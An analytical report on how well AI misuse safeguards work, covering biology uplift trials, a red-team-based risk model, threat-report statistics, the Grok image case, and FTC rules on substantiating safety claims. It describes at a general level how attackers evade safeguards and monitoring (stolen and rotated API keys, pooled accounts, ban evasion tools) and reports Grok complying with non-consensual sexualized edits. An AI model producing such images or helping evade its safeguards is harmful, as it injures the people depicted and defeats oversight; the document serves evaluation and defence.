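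Human trials of AI misuse are usually uplift trials. Researchers randomly assign some people to use a model and others to use only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, then compare how many in each group complete a task. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the task is a harmless proxy that requires similar skills.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in the lab for eight weeks. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Their tasks followed the steps for building a virus from its known genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus.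 They got no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded their samples didn't know who had used a model.

Of the 77 people with access to models, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had planned for, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

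Other results suggest the models helped a little. When the task was growing cells, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without (*p* = 0.059). People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect in 2025, but weak evidence of no effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

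### Novices at a computer

Models helped much more when the whole task was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no science background and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and they typically did one task each, with or without models.

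Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or about three and a half times. The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that the experts had also taken without AI. The models alone often scored even higher than the novices using them.

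The two trials are consistent with each other. In the laboratory, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents for assembling genetic material. Making a biological weapon takes both knowledge and practical laboratory skill, so a high score on written problems probably overstates the danger. But all these models date from 2025. Novices using models averaged 0.277 on one virology test, and Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the same test on its own in 2026.

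### Did safeguards get in the way?

Unlike the people in the laboratory trial, Zhang and colleagues' participants used models with safeguards. According to the abstract, 89.6 percent of those with models reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the safeguards, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds.

After each task, participants wrote a few notes. Another AI model then read the notes and marked 10.4 percent of participants as having described a struggle with refusals or filters. The other 89.6 percent were counted as having had no trouble, even if they never mentioned the subject. The instructions asked people when the model had been unhelpful or frustrating, but did not specifically ask about safeguards. A separate code, "LLM refusal", can't be a reliable count of refusals, because it applied to 24.7 percent of people with models and 22.1 percent of the control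 group, who weren't allowed to use any.

Many of the problems were ordinary laboratory questions that a safeguard should let through. Participants could switch to another model if one refused, and only 11 percent used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with stricter safeguards.

There are signs that safeguards did matter on the task closest to weapons work, a long design problem about constructing a new virus. When the researchers ran four models on it without human users, two refused most or all of the prompts. The task was also the only one of the eight tests on which people with models did no better than people without them (0.534 against 0.582). Zhang and colleagues think this was because all participants received the key scientific paper, but they list refusals as another limitation of the result.

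The study shows that novices still got a lot of help on these problems from models with 2025 safeguards. Because nobody in the study used the same models without the safeguards, it can't show how much the safeguards reduced that help.

### Anthropic's small trials

Anthropic runs uplift trials before some releases, but with far fewer people. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also criticize earlier uplift studies for having samples as small as 8 to 10 people.

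A 2026 virology trial compared two generations of models. Participants who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, while those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent.

For Claude Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, Anthropic asked ten chemists with PhDs to work on a novel chemical agent, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift over the internet-only group, but that group was so small that one unusually weak chemist could account for much of the difference. In another trial, five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological scenario with the model's help. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, though every plan had critical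 gaps. Anthropic doesn't describe any teams working without the model, so this uplift is the participants' own impression.

Such impressions vary a lot. Anthropic reported experts' ratings of the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2. Two of the three chemists likened the model to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, recommends that Anthropic scale up its human-run tests and calls for independent risk assessments.

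### The missing group

A trial needs three groups to measure what a safeguard does: people with ordinary tools, people with the unprotected model, and people with the same model behind its safeguards. None of these trials had all three groups.

| Trial | Ordinary tools only | Model with safeguards off | Model with safeguards on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | 76 people | 77 people (filters off) | None |
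| Zhang and colleagues, computer | Yes | None | Yes |
| Anthropic, chemists | 3 people | 7 people | None |
| Anthropic, biology teams | None described | 5 teams | None |

Anthropic removed the safeguards to learn what the model could do at its most helpful. It explained in September that refusals would have lowered the scores in its red-teaming and uplift trials. A trial of the safeguards would measure that drop in scores. Anthropic also judged that its biology filters and access controls "significantly reduce the risks" compared with releasing Fable 5 without them, a claim that only a comparison with and without the safeguards could test. The claim may well be true, given how much biology the filters blocked at launch, but no trial measured the size of the reduction.

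The AI Security Institute ran the closest thing to a protected-model comparison, with more than 20,000 tests of help with fraud on 14 models with different safeguards. The tests scored the models' answers, not what people did with them. The models also differed in ability, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the safeguards.

Liking trials already use a version of this design, with the old tablet, the new tablet and a placebo. The FDA's formula for the percent reduction in liking also works for a safeguard, with the ordinary-tools group in place of the neutral score. If *C* is the success rate with ordinary tools, *U* the rate with the unprotected model and *P* the rate with the protected one, then

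share of uplift removed = (*U* − *P*) / (*U* − *C*).

If 5 percent of participants succeed with ordinary tools, 25 percent with the unprotected model and 15 percent with the protected one, the safeguard has removed half of the uplift. By the standard formula, detecting the difference between 15 and 25 percent with 80 percent power would take about 250 people per group, or 750 in all, nearly five times as many as in the laboratory trial. The unprotected model must also clearly help with the task, or there is no measured uplift for a safeguard to remove. It did not clearly help on the core laboratory tasks in 2025.

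An uplift trial measures whether people can do something, whereas a liking trial measures whether they want the drug. Volunteers in a liking trial resemble the people the tablet is meant to deter, but those in an uplift trial are students and scientists who presumably have no wish to hurt anyone. They may give up sooner than a determined attacker would when a filter keeps blocking them. Unlike volunteers in a blinded liking trial, they also know which group they are in, which could affect how hard they try.

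### From red-team time to a risk estimate

Even a perfect three-group trial would measure only what people can do when paid to try. The amount of misuse also depends on how many people try and how long they keep going. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to account for these factors. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is for an imaginary company whose unprotected model could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The company has to show that the protected model adds no more than a fixed amount of expected harm.

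Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of an attack. Red-teamers try to get answers from the protected model, and the company records how the time they need grows with the number of requests answered. Constant bans would disrupt this test, so a separate team works out how long it takes to get around a ban, and the company adds that time to the total.

The company then puts the result into an "uplift model", which calculates

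risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* will succeed, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across people who give up at different times. The company calculates the risk with the protected model and subtracts the risk if it had not released the model.

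In the calculation, safeguards delay the attacker. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 30 requests and makes one a day, after which the chance of success is 10 percent. Of 1,000 people who try, 400 are willing to spend 30 days, so 40 succeed with the unprotected model. The red team finds that evading the safeguards for all 30 requests takes another 60 days. If only 50 of the 1,000 would spend 90 days, 5 succeed. If 1 would have succeeded without the model, the safeguards have cut the model's uplift from 39 extra successes to 4, or by about 90 percent.

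But if 200 people are willing to spend 90 days, then 20 succeed, and the safeguards have removed only about half of the uplift. The red team's finding is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from a guess about how persistent attackers are.

| Input | Source | Measured or guessed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time needed to evade safeguards | Red-teaming, adjusted for bans and extrapolated | Mostly measured |
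| Requests per day with the unprotected model | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities | Partly measured |
| Chance of success with the unprotected model | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities | Partly measured |
| Chance of success without the model | Experts | Guessed |
| Time people are willing to spend | Experts | Guessed |
| Number of attempts per year | Experts | Guessed |
| Damage per successful attempt | Experts | Guessed |

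Uplift trials could usefully replace some of the guesses about success, which can be far too high. In a companion study to the laboratory trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group would finish the core tasks. The first prediction was nearly twice the actual rate, and the second was about five times the actual rate.

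Clymer and colleagues also list six simplifying assumptions, "some of which are false", and argue that a company can make all of them conservative, so that they err toward overstating the risk. One is that the number of attempts per year is fixed. This is conservative if safeguards discourage some people from trying, but not if news of a working jailbreak attracts more. Another is that people send the protected model the same requests in the same order as they would send an unprotected one, and just take longer. In practice, some would move to a rival model. The calculation can allow for that only if the experts' estimate of success without the model includes help from its rivals, which the experts would also have to guess.

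### Updating the estimate after release

The imaginary company keeps testing after release. Its red team watches social media and black markets for new jailbreaks, and the company recalculates the risk as the evasion time changes. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the company has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation where a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because a novice's project takes a long time. That figure depends on the example settings, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary. They also acknowledge that the approach works poorly for harms that need only a few requests, since a user could do the damage before the company reacts.

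These updates use more red-teaming to improve the estimate of how hard the safeguards currently are to evade, which was already the best-measured input. They don't measure how many people are trying to evade the safeguards or when those people give up.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds that a company that knows how long its filters hold up still has to decide whether that is long enough, and that a stated risk limit makes the decision transparent. Without a model, someone at the company makes the same guesses about attackers privately. Once those guesses are written down, an outsider can dispute the guess about how persistent attackers are and see how much the answer changes. An interactive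 version of the toy model is available online.

That is a good reason to use the model, but it doesn't make the final number reliable. If the experts' estimate of the number of attempts is off by a factor of ten, so is the estimated risk. The model is more reliable for estimating the share of uplift that a safeguard removes. The number of attempts and the damage per success appear in every term of that calculation, so they cancel out as long as the safeguard doesn't change them. The result then depends on the evasion time, the chances of success and the persistence of attackers. Red teams can measure the evasion time, and trials can improve the estimates of success. A company could start estimating persistence from its own records of how often blocked users try again before they stop.

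## Misuse records from AI systems in public use

AI companies can see what blocked users do next, but what they publish from their records is mostly stories about the criminals, spies and propagandists they caught. Governments publish warnings and counts of cyberattacks, and journalists and campaign groups sometimes run their own tests. These sources are the closest AI has to the poison-center calls and treatment surveys used to study OxyContin, but they are much rougher.

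### What the company threat reports count

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024, and Anthropic and Google publish similar ones. Most describe cases in which investigators found a group misusing the company's models, worked out what it was doing and banned its accounts. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company gets its leads from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources.

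Misuse records can describe individual cases in detail. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network. They used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments, which appeared on X and Telegram under accounts with no open connection to Rybar. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* covers accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticized the United States. The same accounts asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which gave investigators information about the operation that outside counts of misuse could not provide.

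These cases aren't a representative sample, though. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and states that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel examples. Counting the cases in successive reports therefore can't show whether misuse is rising.

Companies do publish some totals, but these measure different things.

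| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 40 networks (OpenAI, February 2024 to October 2025) | Groups OpenAI disrupted and reported | Groups it missed or didn't report, and the size of each group |
| 832 accounts (Anthropic, March 2025 to March 2026) | Accounts banned for malicious cyber activity that left enough detail to analyze | All other bans |
| 1.45 million accounts (Anthropic, second half of 2025) | All banned accounts | How many of them were dangerous |

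The third figure is more than a thousand times the second, although it covers a shorter period. Both are correct, and a company could choose between them depending on whether it wanted to look vigilant or safe. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), mentions that Google disables malicious accounts but doesn't give a number.

Anthropic studied attackers' techniques in the 832 accounts and concluded that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. That may be right, but the sample could exaggerate this use because Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail. Someone who runs a long, complex operation through a chatbot leaves more detail than someone who asks for one scam email.

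### Why more bans can mean less misuse

The number of people a company bans is roughly the number who misuse its product multiplied by the share it catches. If a company bans 300 people one year and 480 the next, outsiders who see only these totals can't tell whether more people misused the product, the company caught a larger share of them, or both.

| | First year | Second year, if misuse fell | Second year, if misuse rose |
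| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People misusing the model | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 |
| Share the company catches | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| People banned | 300 | 480 | 480 |

A company's bans could rise by 60 percent from one year to the next because misuse rose by 60 percent and detection didn't improve, or because the company became much better at finding misuse even as misuse fell by 40 percent. A fall in bans could likewise mean either less misuse or worse detection.

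Dividing the case count by the number of active accounts would correct for growth in the product's use, but not for changes in detection, which may be large. OpenAI started investigating the Cambodian scam group after a tip from WhatsApp, so its case count depends partly on how much other companies tell it. Companies also retrain their filters and monitoring tools, sometimes in response to cases they have just published.

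The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people misusing a system. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a China-linked group try to use a public script that gets past CAPTCHA and text-message checks to register premium AI accounts, then cancels them immediately. If a company bans one such account and the attacker opens five more, the company may eventually record six bans for one attacker.

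Stolen access causes the opposite error. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. Anthropic reports that the attacker rotated between keys, so the malicious requests blended in with real customers' requests. Until someone notices the theft, the company's records show a small increase in a paying customer's use.

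Anthropic wrote in its August 2025 threat report that its measures against misuse were "generally effective", and described cases in which criminals had misused Claude. Both can be true, because ten failures would be a very good result if there had been a million attempts, though not if there had been twenty. Readers can't tell how effective the measures were without an estimate of the total number of attempts, including undetected ones.

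### No attacks found on Claude Fable

Anthropic's 2026 report contains one comparison between products. The misuse cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a case of illicit distillation (collecting a model's answers to train another model), involved Fable or Mythos. In the section on cyberattacks, Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks.

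If attackers want the most capable model, their absence from Fable is some evidence that the safeguards deterred or stopped them. But Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for a time and restricts access to Mythos, so fewer people could use either model. The report also covers only selected cases that Anthropic detected. The rate of confirmed misuse per million users of each model, over the months when all the models were on sale, would be much more informative.

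Attackers also achieved a lot without Fable. One group of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data for ransom, copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products could detect its malware, then modify and rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. So Fable's safeguards could have reduced misuse of Fable while reducing attacks overall only slightly.

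Anthropic also tries to judge uplift in these cases by asking how much AI increased an attacker's speed, scale and depth. It concluded that lone operators had sustained campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. This is an expert's estimate with no comparison group. Without AI, some of the attackers might have found other help.

OpenAI described a smaller effect in October 2025, when it wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster and didn't gain new offensive abilities from its models. The two assessments probably differ partly because models improved a great deal in the following year. But they are also compatible, since speed alone can increase the number of victims. A safeguard that only slows attackers down could therefore still prevent harm.

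### Official warnings and attack counts

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency based this on reports from organizations in several sectors of attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that direct an AI model through the steps of a break-in. Security professionals built many of them to test their clients' defenses. The agency found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

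"Marked rise" describes a trend without giving a rate. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that three weeks earlier, when the agency launched its annual review on November 3, officials pointed to surging numbers of newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both accounts could be correct. If criminals start using AI for break-ins they would otherwise have done by hand, AI-assisted attacks will rise even if the total number of attacks stays the same.

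Google's figures point to a real increase in the flaws and exploits available to attackers. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that disclosures of flaws and exploits for them nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-day exploits, which use a flaw before a fix exists, reached 22 in August, against an average of 8 a month in 2025. That gap is too large to be ordinary monthly variation, but it compares one unusually high month with a yearly average. Google also complained about the large number of AI-written exploits that don't work, so a count of published exploits may overstate the danger.

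Japan has an actual count of incidents. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (fewer than 7 a day). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count includes unauthorized access with or without it. Breaches also aren't independent. In one of Anthropic's cases, the attackers broke into a single software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. If every customer had filed a report, that attack would have been counted about 200 times.

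The FBI has issued warnings rather than counts. On November 13, it warned that attackers had used a framework called ARTEX against banks, hospitals, government agencies and others since at least August. On December 5, it warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world, Newsweek reported. Such warnings help defenders spot attacks, but they can also raise the number of reports, because a company that has read about ARTEX is more likely to recognize it in its own records.

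None of this proves that the safeguards on commercial models failed. The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An open model is one whose developer publishes the files needed to run it, so anyone with suitable hardware can use it without an account. If an attacker used an open model, the attack is not evidence about the filters on Claude or ChatGPT.

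Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The script had long explanatory comments, textbook formatting and a severity score that the AI had apparently made up. Google had high confidence that a model had helped and did not believe it was Gemini, but these features don't show which model it was. Surveillance of OxyContin had a similar problem because some people didn't know which tablet they had taken, and victims of a cyberattack know even less about the attacker's tools.

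Investigators sometimes find an attacker's tools by luck. Google found a server that an attacker had left open to the internet, which held a system called exploit_agent. The system compared a web application's code before and after a security fix, looked for the flaw, wrote an attack and launched it without human help. It was connected to several leading commercial models and to models on the attacker's own machines. This is closer to evidence that a safeguard failed, although investigators would still need the logs to know which model wrote the attack and which only did harmless steps. The case may also be unrepresentative, because attackers who leave their servers exposed are probably not the most careful ones.

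A national count can't show whether attacks would have risen even faster without the safeguards. For the same reason, a year with fewer attacks wouldn't prove that the safeguards had worked.

### The limits on Grok's image editing

The nearest thing to a natural experiment on an AI safeguard involved sexualized images. In late December 2025, many users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million in nine days. The two estimates average roughly 270,000 and at least 200,000 images a day, which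 is fairly close given their different methods.

In the second week of January 2026, X first let only paying subscribers request images from Grok on its network, then announced that it would stop Grok from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing. For researchers, this case has two advantages over any threat report: the restrictions came within days of each other, which gives a clear before and after, and the images were public, so outsiders could count them without the company's permission.

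Reuters tested Grok after the announcement. Its reporters uploaded photos of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualized versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 percent) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67 percent) in late January. With samples this small, the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.10). Both rounds also came after the limits, so they measure how much Grok still allowed, not how much the limits had changed its behavior. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar requests.

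But Reuters also noted that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing the earlier flood of images. The two findings are consistent if X had mainly closed the most public way of making them. Anyone who still wanted such an image could ask the chatbot in private, where outsiders can't count the results. So changes to the product probably greatly reduced the number of public images, but the change in private ones is unknown, and there is no good estimate of the total.

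Even the public decline can't be credited to the technical limits alone. Regulators opened investigations during the same weeks, some countries blocked Grok, and the news coverage may have scared off users who had thought of the images as a joke. One useful comparison would have been the number of such images made with other tools and posted on X over the same weeks.

### Stolen accounts, resellers and open models

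An attacker whose account is banned has several ways to continue, and each defeats a different set of safeguards.

| Next step | Account ban | Refusal training and filters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open a new account | Evaded until the company notices | Still apply |
| Use a stolen key or a reseller | Evaded until the company or the owner notices | Still apply, unless the owner has special access |
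| Use another company's model | Evaded | The other company's apply |
| Run an open model | No account to ban | The user can often remove them |

Stolen access and open models bear on different claims about mitigations, though news reports tend to group them together as ways around safeguards. An attacker with stolen access is still using the same product, behind the same filters, under someone else's name, so stolen access matters most for claims about bans and vetting. For claims about filters, the important substitute is an open model, which attackers can switch to as OxyContin users switched to heroin.

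Stealing access to AI systems has become a business. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed a China-linked group using a tool that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts and spreads requests across them, and warned that similar tools can hide individual traffic patterns from safety monitoring. CyberInsider, summarizing Google's September report, describes an attacker's dashboard that organized and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including logins for AI services. Attackers also steal keys during other crimes, as when the ShinyHunters affiliates found a victim's AI keys, switched to them for their own work, and used one for about three weeks.

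Some of the resellers are frauds. Anthropic described one group that offered discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, while its software stole their logins for resale. In a survey about which model they used, those customers would have given the wrong answer without knowing it.

Underground prices for compromised AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. Bans may have made working accounts scarcer, or more criminals may want them. The second explanation seems at least as likely given what else happened that year, but prices alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

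The trade in stolen Claude accounts suggests that open models are not yet a full replacement. Nobody would pay for a stolen account, or risk using one, if a free model did the job as well. One Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days as part of the effort. The model's access controls held against every attempt. Meanwhile, the group kept attacking other targets with stolen keys for existing models.

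The best open models trail the best closed ones by some months. This limits what a safeguard on a leading model can achieve, because attackers will use whichever model helps them most. In the earlier example of an uplift trial, the safeguard cut the success rate from 25 to 15 percent, which removed half of the uplift. Suppose 20 percent would succeed with an open model. Attackers blocked by the safeguard would switch to that model, and the success rate would fall only from 25 to 20 percent. The safeguard would then prevent half as many successes as the trial implied. Once open models reach 25 percent, the safeguard would no longer prevent any successes on that task.

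A delay of some months may still be worth having, because it gives software companies time to find and fix flaws before every attacker has a model that can exploit them. The argument is weaker for biology, because nobody can fix the human body's weaknesses the way companies patch software.

There is little data on how many people switch to another model after one blocks them. OpenAI described a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models, and the NCSC named open models and resellers as sources of cheap attacks. These observations show that attackers combine and change models, but not what share of people refused by one model moved to another, what share gave up, or whether those who moved got equally good help. The surveys of OxyContin users in treatment, though flawed, at least asked people directly what they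 had done after the tablet changed.

### Casual misusers and determined attackers

Friction probably deters some people much more than others. The Grok images came from a very large number of users who could get one by typing a short reply under a photo. Setting up an open image model takes hardware, some skill and an evening's work, and most of those users probably never did it. The decline on X is consistent with this, though publicity and private use make it harder to interpret. It is still the best evidence in these records that a safeguard can reduce misuse by making it less convenient.

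Professional attackers respond differently, by building tools to get around account checks. Google described automatic sign-up, CAPTCHA solvers, and browsers that disguise the user's device. The effort needed to build these tools is a real effect of the safeguards, but much of the software is now public, so each new attacker needs less effort than the first. Google also wrote in May that attackers had not achieved a breakthrough in bypassing the core security logic of leading models, which suggests that they found it easier to steal or disguise access than to defeat the model itself.

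How much harm a safeguard prevents then depends on who causes most of it. Suppose 10,000 casual misusers harm one person each, and 20 professional groups harm 1,000 people each. A new safeguard deters 90 percent of the casual misusers and 2 of the 20 groups. The number of misusers falls by about 90 percent, from 10,020 to 1,018, but the number of victims falls by only 37 percent, from 30,000 to 19,000. For sexualized images, where a single user with a photo can do serious harm, the casual group may well matter more. For data theft, a company could ban nearly everyone who misuses its model and still not prevent most of the damage.

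## The legal duty to substantiate AI safety claims

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" before making any objective claim about a product. A company would therefore need evidence before advertising that its safeguard had greatly reduced the number of people misusing its model. That claim could be true even if the safeguard deterred few professional criminals, as long as it deterred most casual misusers.

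### A reasonable basis before the claim

The FTC (1984) set out this rule in a policy statement that its commissioners still cite. An objective claim implies that the company has support for it, and people would rely on the claim less if they knew the company had none. A company without that support therefore breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true. Evidence it gathers later may persuade the FTC not to sue, or to seek a narrower order, but does not undo the violation.

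If an ad refers to a particular kind of support, as in "tests prove", the FTC requires the company to have at least that support. Otherwise, the evidence required depends on six factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. For a biology filter, these factors conflict. A false claim could contribute to many deaths, which favors requiring strong evidence, but a large human trial is expensive and experts mostly rely on red-teaming. The FTC might well accept red-teaming as support for a claim that a filter blocks most known attacks. It would be poor support for a claim that fewer people misuse the model, because red-teaming doesn't measure how many people do.

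When the FTC settles a case, its order often replaces this flexible standard with a defined one. An order against the scanner company Evolv, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), requires "competent and reliable evidence", defined as tests, studies or other evidence based on professional expertise. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated the evidence objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts as giving accurate results. The evidence must also be sufficient in light of everything else known, so the company can't rely on one favorable test and ignore three unfavorable ones.

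That definition leaves much undecided for AI, because the profession hasn't agreed on its methods. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), wrote that standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing and will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

The rule may not cover every claim about misuse, because a claim is legally deceptive only if it is likely to affect consumers' decisions. A school buys a weapons scanner to protect its own students, but a chatbot subscriber isn't paying for protection from other subscribers' weapons projects. A company could therefore argue that its claims about biology filters don't influence the purchase. That argument is weaker for business customers, who may choose a supplier partly for its safety record.

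### Weapons scanners, face recognition and AI-text detection

Evolv sold AI-powered scanners to more than 800 schools in 40 states. According to the FTC, the company claimed the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items such as laptops, and cut labor costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. After the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50 percent.

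Evolv might have been able to support each half of its claim separately, by citing weapons caught at a high sensitivity setting and harmless items ignored at a low one. But customers needed both at the same setting. The order therefore lists detecting weapons, ignoring harmless items, and doing both together as separate claims that each need evidence. Likewise, a company that advertises how many attacks its AI filter blocks should also report how many harmless requests the same version refuses.

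NBC Chicago also reported that Evolv released a 25-page report on an outside test, a 2021 trial at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in which the scanner performed relatively well. A 52-page report became public only because someone released it by mistake in response to a records request. It gave a 58 percent detection rate for knives and described two small handguns that the scanner missed on two passes.

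Evolv had called the testers "fully independent". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), written by the FTC's current chair, recounts the complaint's allegations that Evolv helped them design the experiment, worked with them to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at their conferences. The FTC objected that Evolv had not told customers about its role. Developers often have good reasons to work closely with outside testers. For example, a red team may need access to a model's hidden reasoning.

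The court entered the order on December 5, 2024. Evolv admitted no wrongdoing, but it may no longer make claims about its scanners' performance or test results without competent and reliable evidence. It also had to let some schools that had signed up between 17 and 32 months earlier cancel their contracts.

In the same month, the FTC challenged several claims by IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software for home security systems. The company said its software was among the most accurate on the market, had "zero gender or racial bias", was trained on millions of faces and could not be fooled by a photo or video. The software was not among the hundred best algorithms tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory. Its error rates differed by sex and race, and its training images came from about 100,000 people, with computer-made variants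 added.

The last claim is the most like an AI company's claim about jailbreaks, because it concerns people who deliberately try to defeat the product. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked enough evidence for such a categorical statement, and it did not have to show that anyone had fooled the software. A claim that nobody can jailbreak a model would be open to the same objection, even if no jailbreak were known.

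In a second concurring statement, Ferguson (2024) explained why he supported the charge about bias although people disagree about what "bias" means. IntelliVision could have specified a definition but did not, so it had to substantiate its claim under every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates across groups. "Reduces misuse" is at least as ambiguous, since it could mean less misuse of the product or less misuse overall. By Ferguson's reasoning, a company that doesn't specify which it means would need evidence for both.

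In January 2025, the FTC unanimously approved a final order that forbids IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy, bias or resistance to spoofing without competent and reliable testing. The proposed text, in the FTC's *Decision and Order*, also requires the company to record its test methods and keep any evidence that contradicts its claims. Keeping contradictory evidence would be useful for AI safeguards too, because a company that tests many versions of a filter against many sets of prompts will nearly always get at least one impressive result.

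Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose text. The complaint says that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, whereas Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing text (FTC, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI*, 2025). A high score on one set of texts was therefore no basis for a claim about another. Refusal rates have the same problem because they depend heavily on the choice of prompts.

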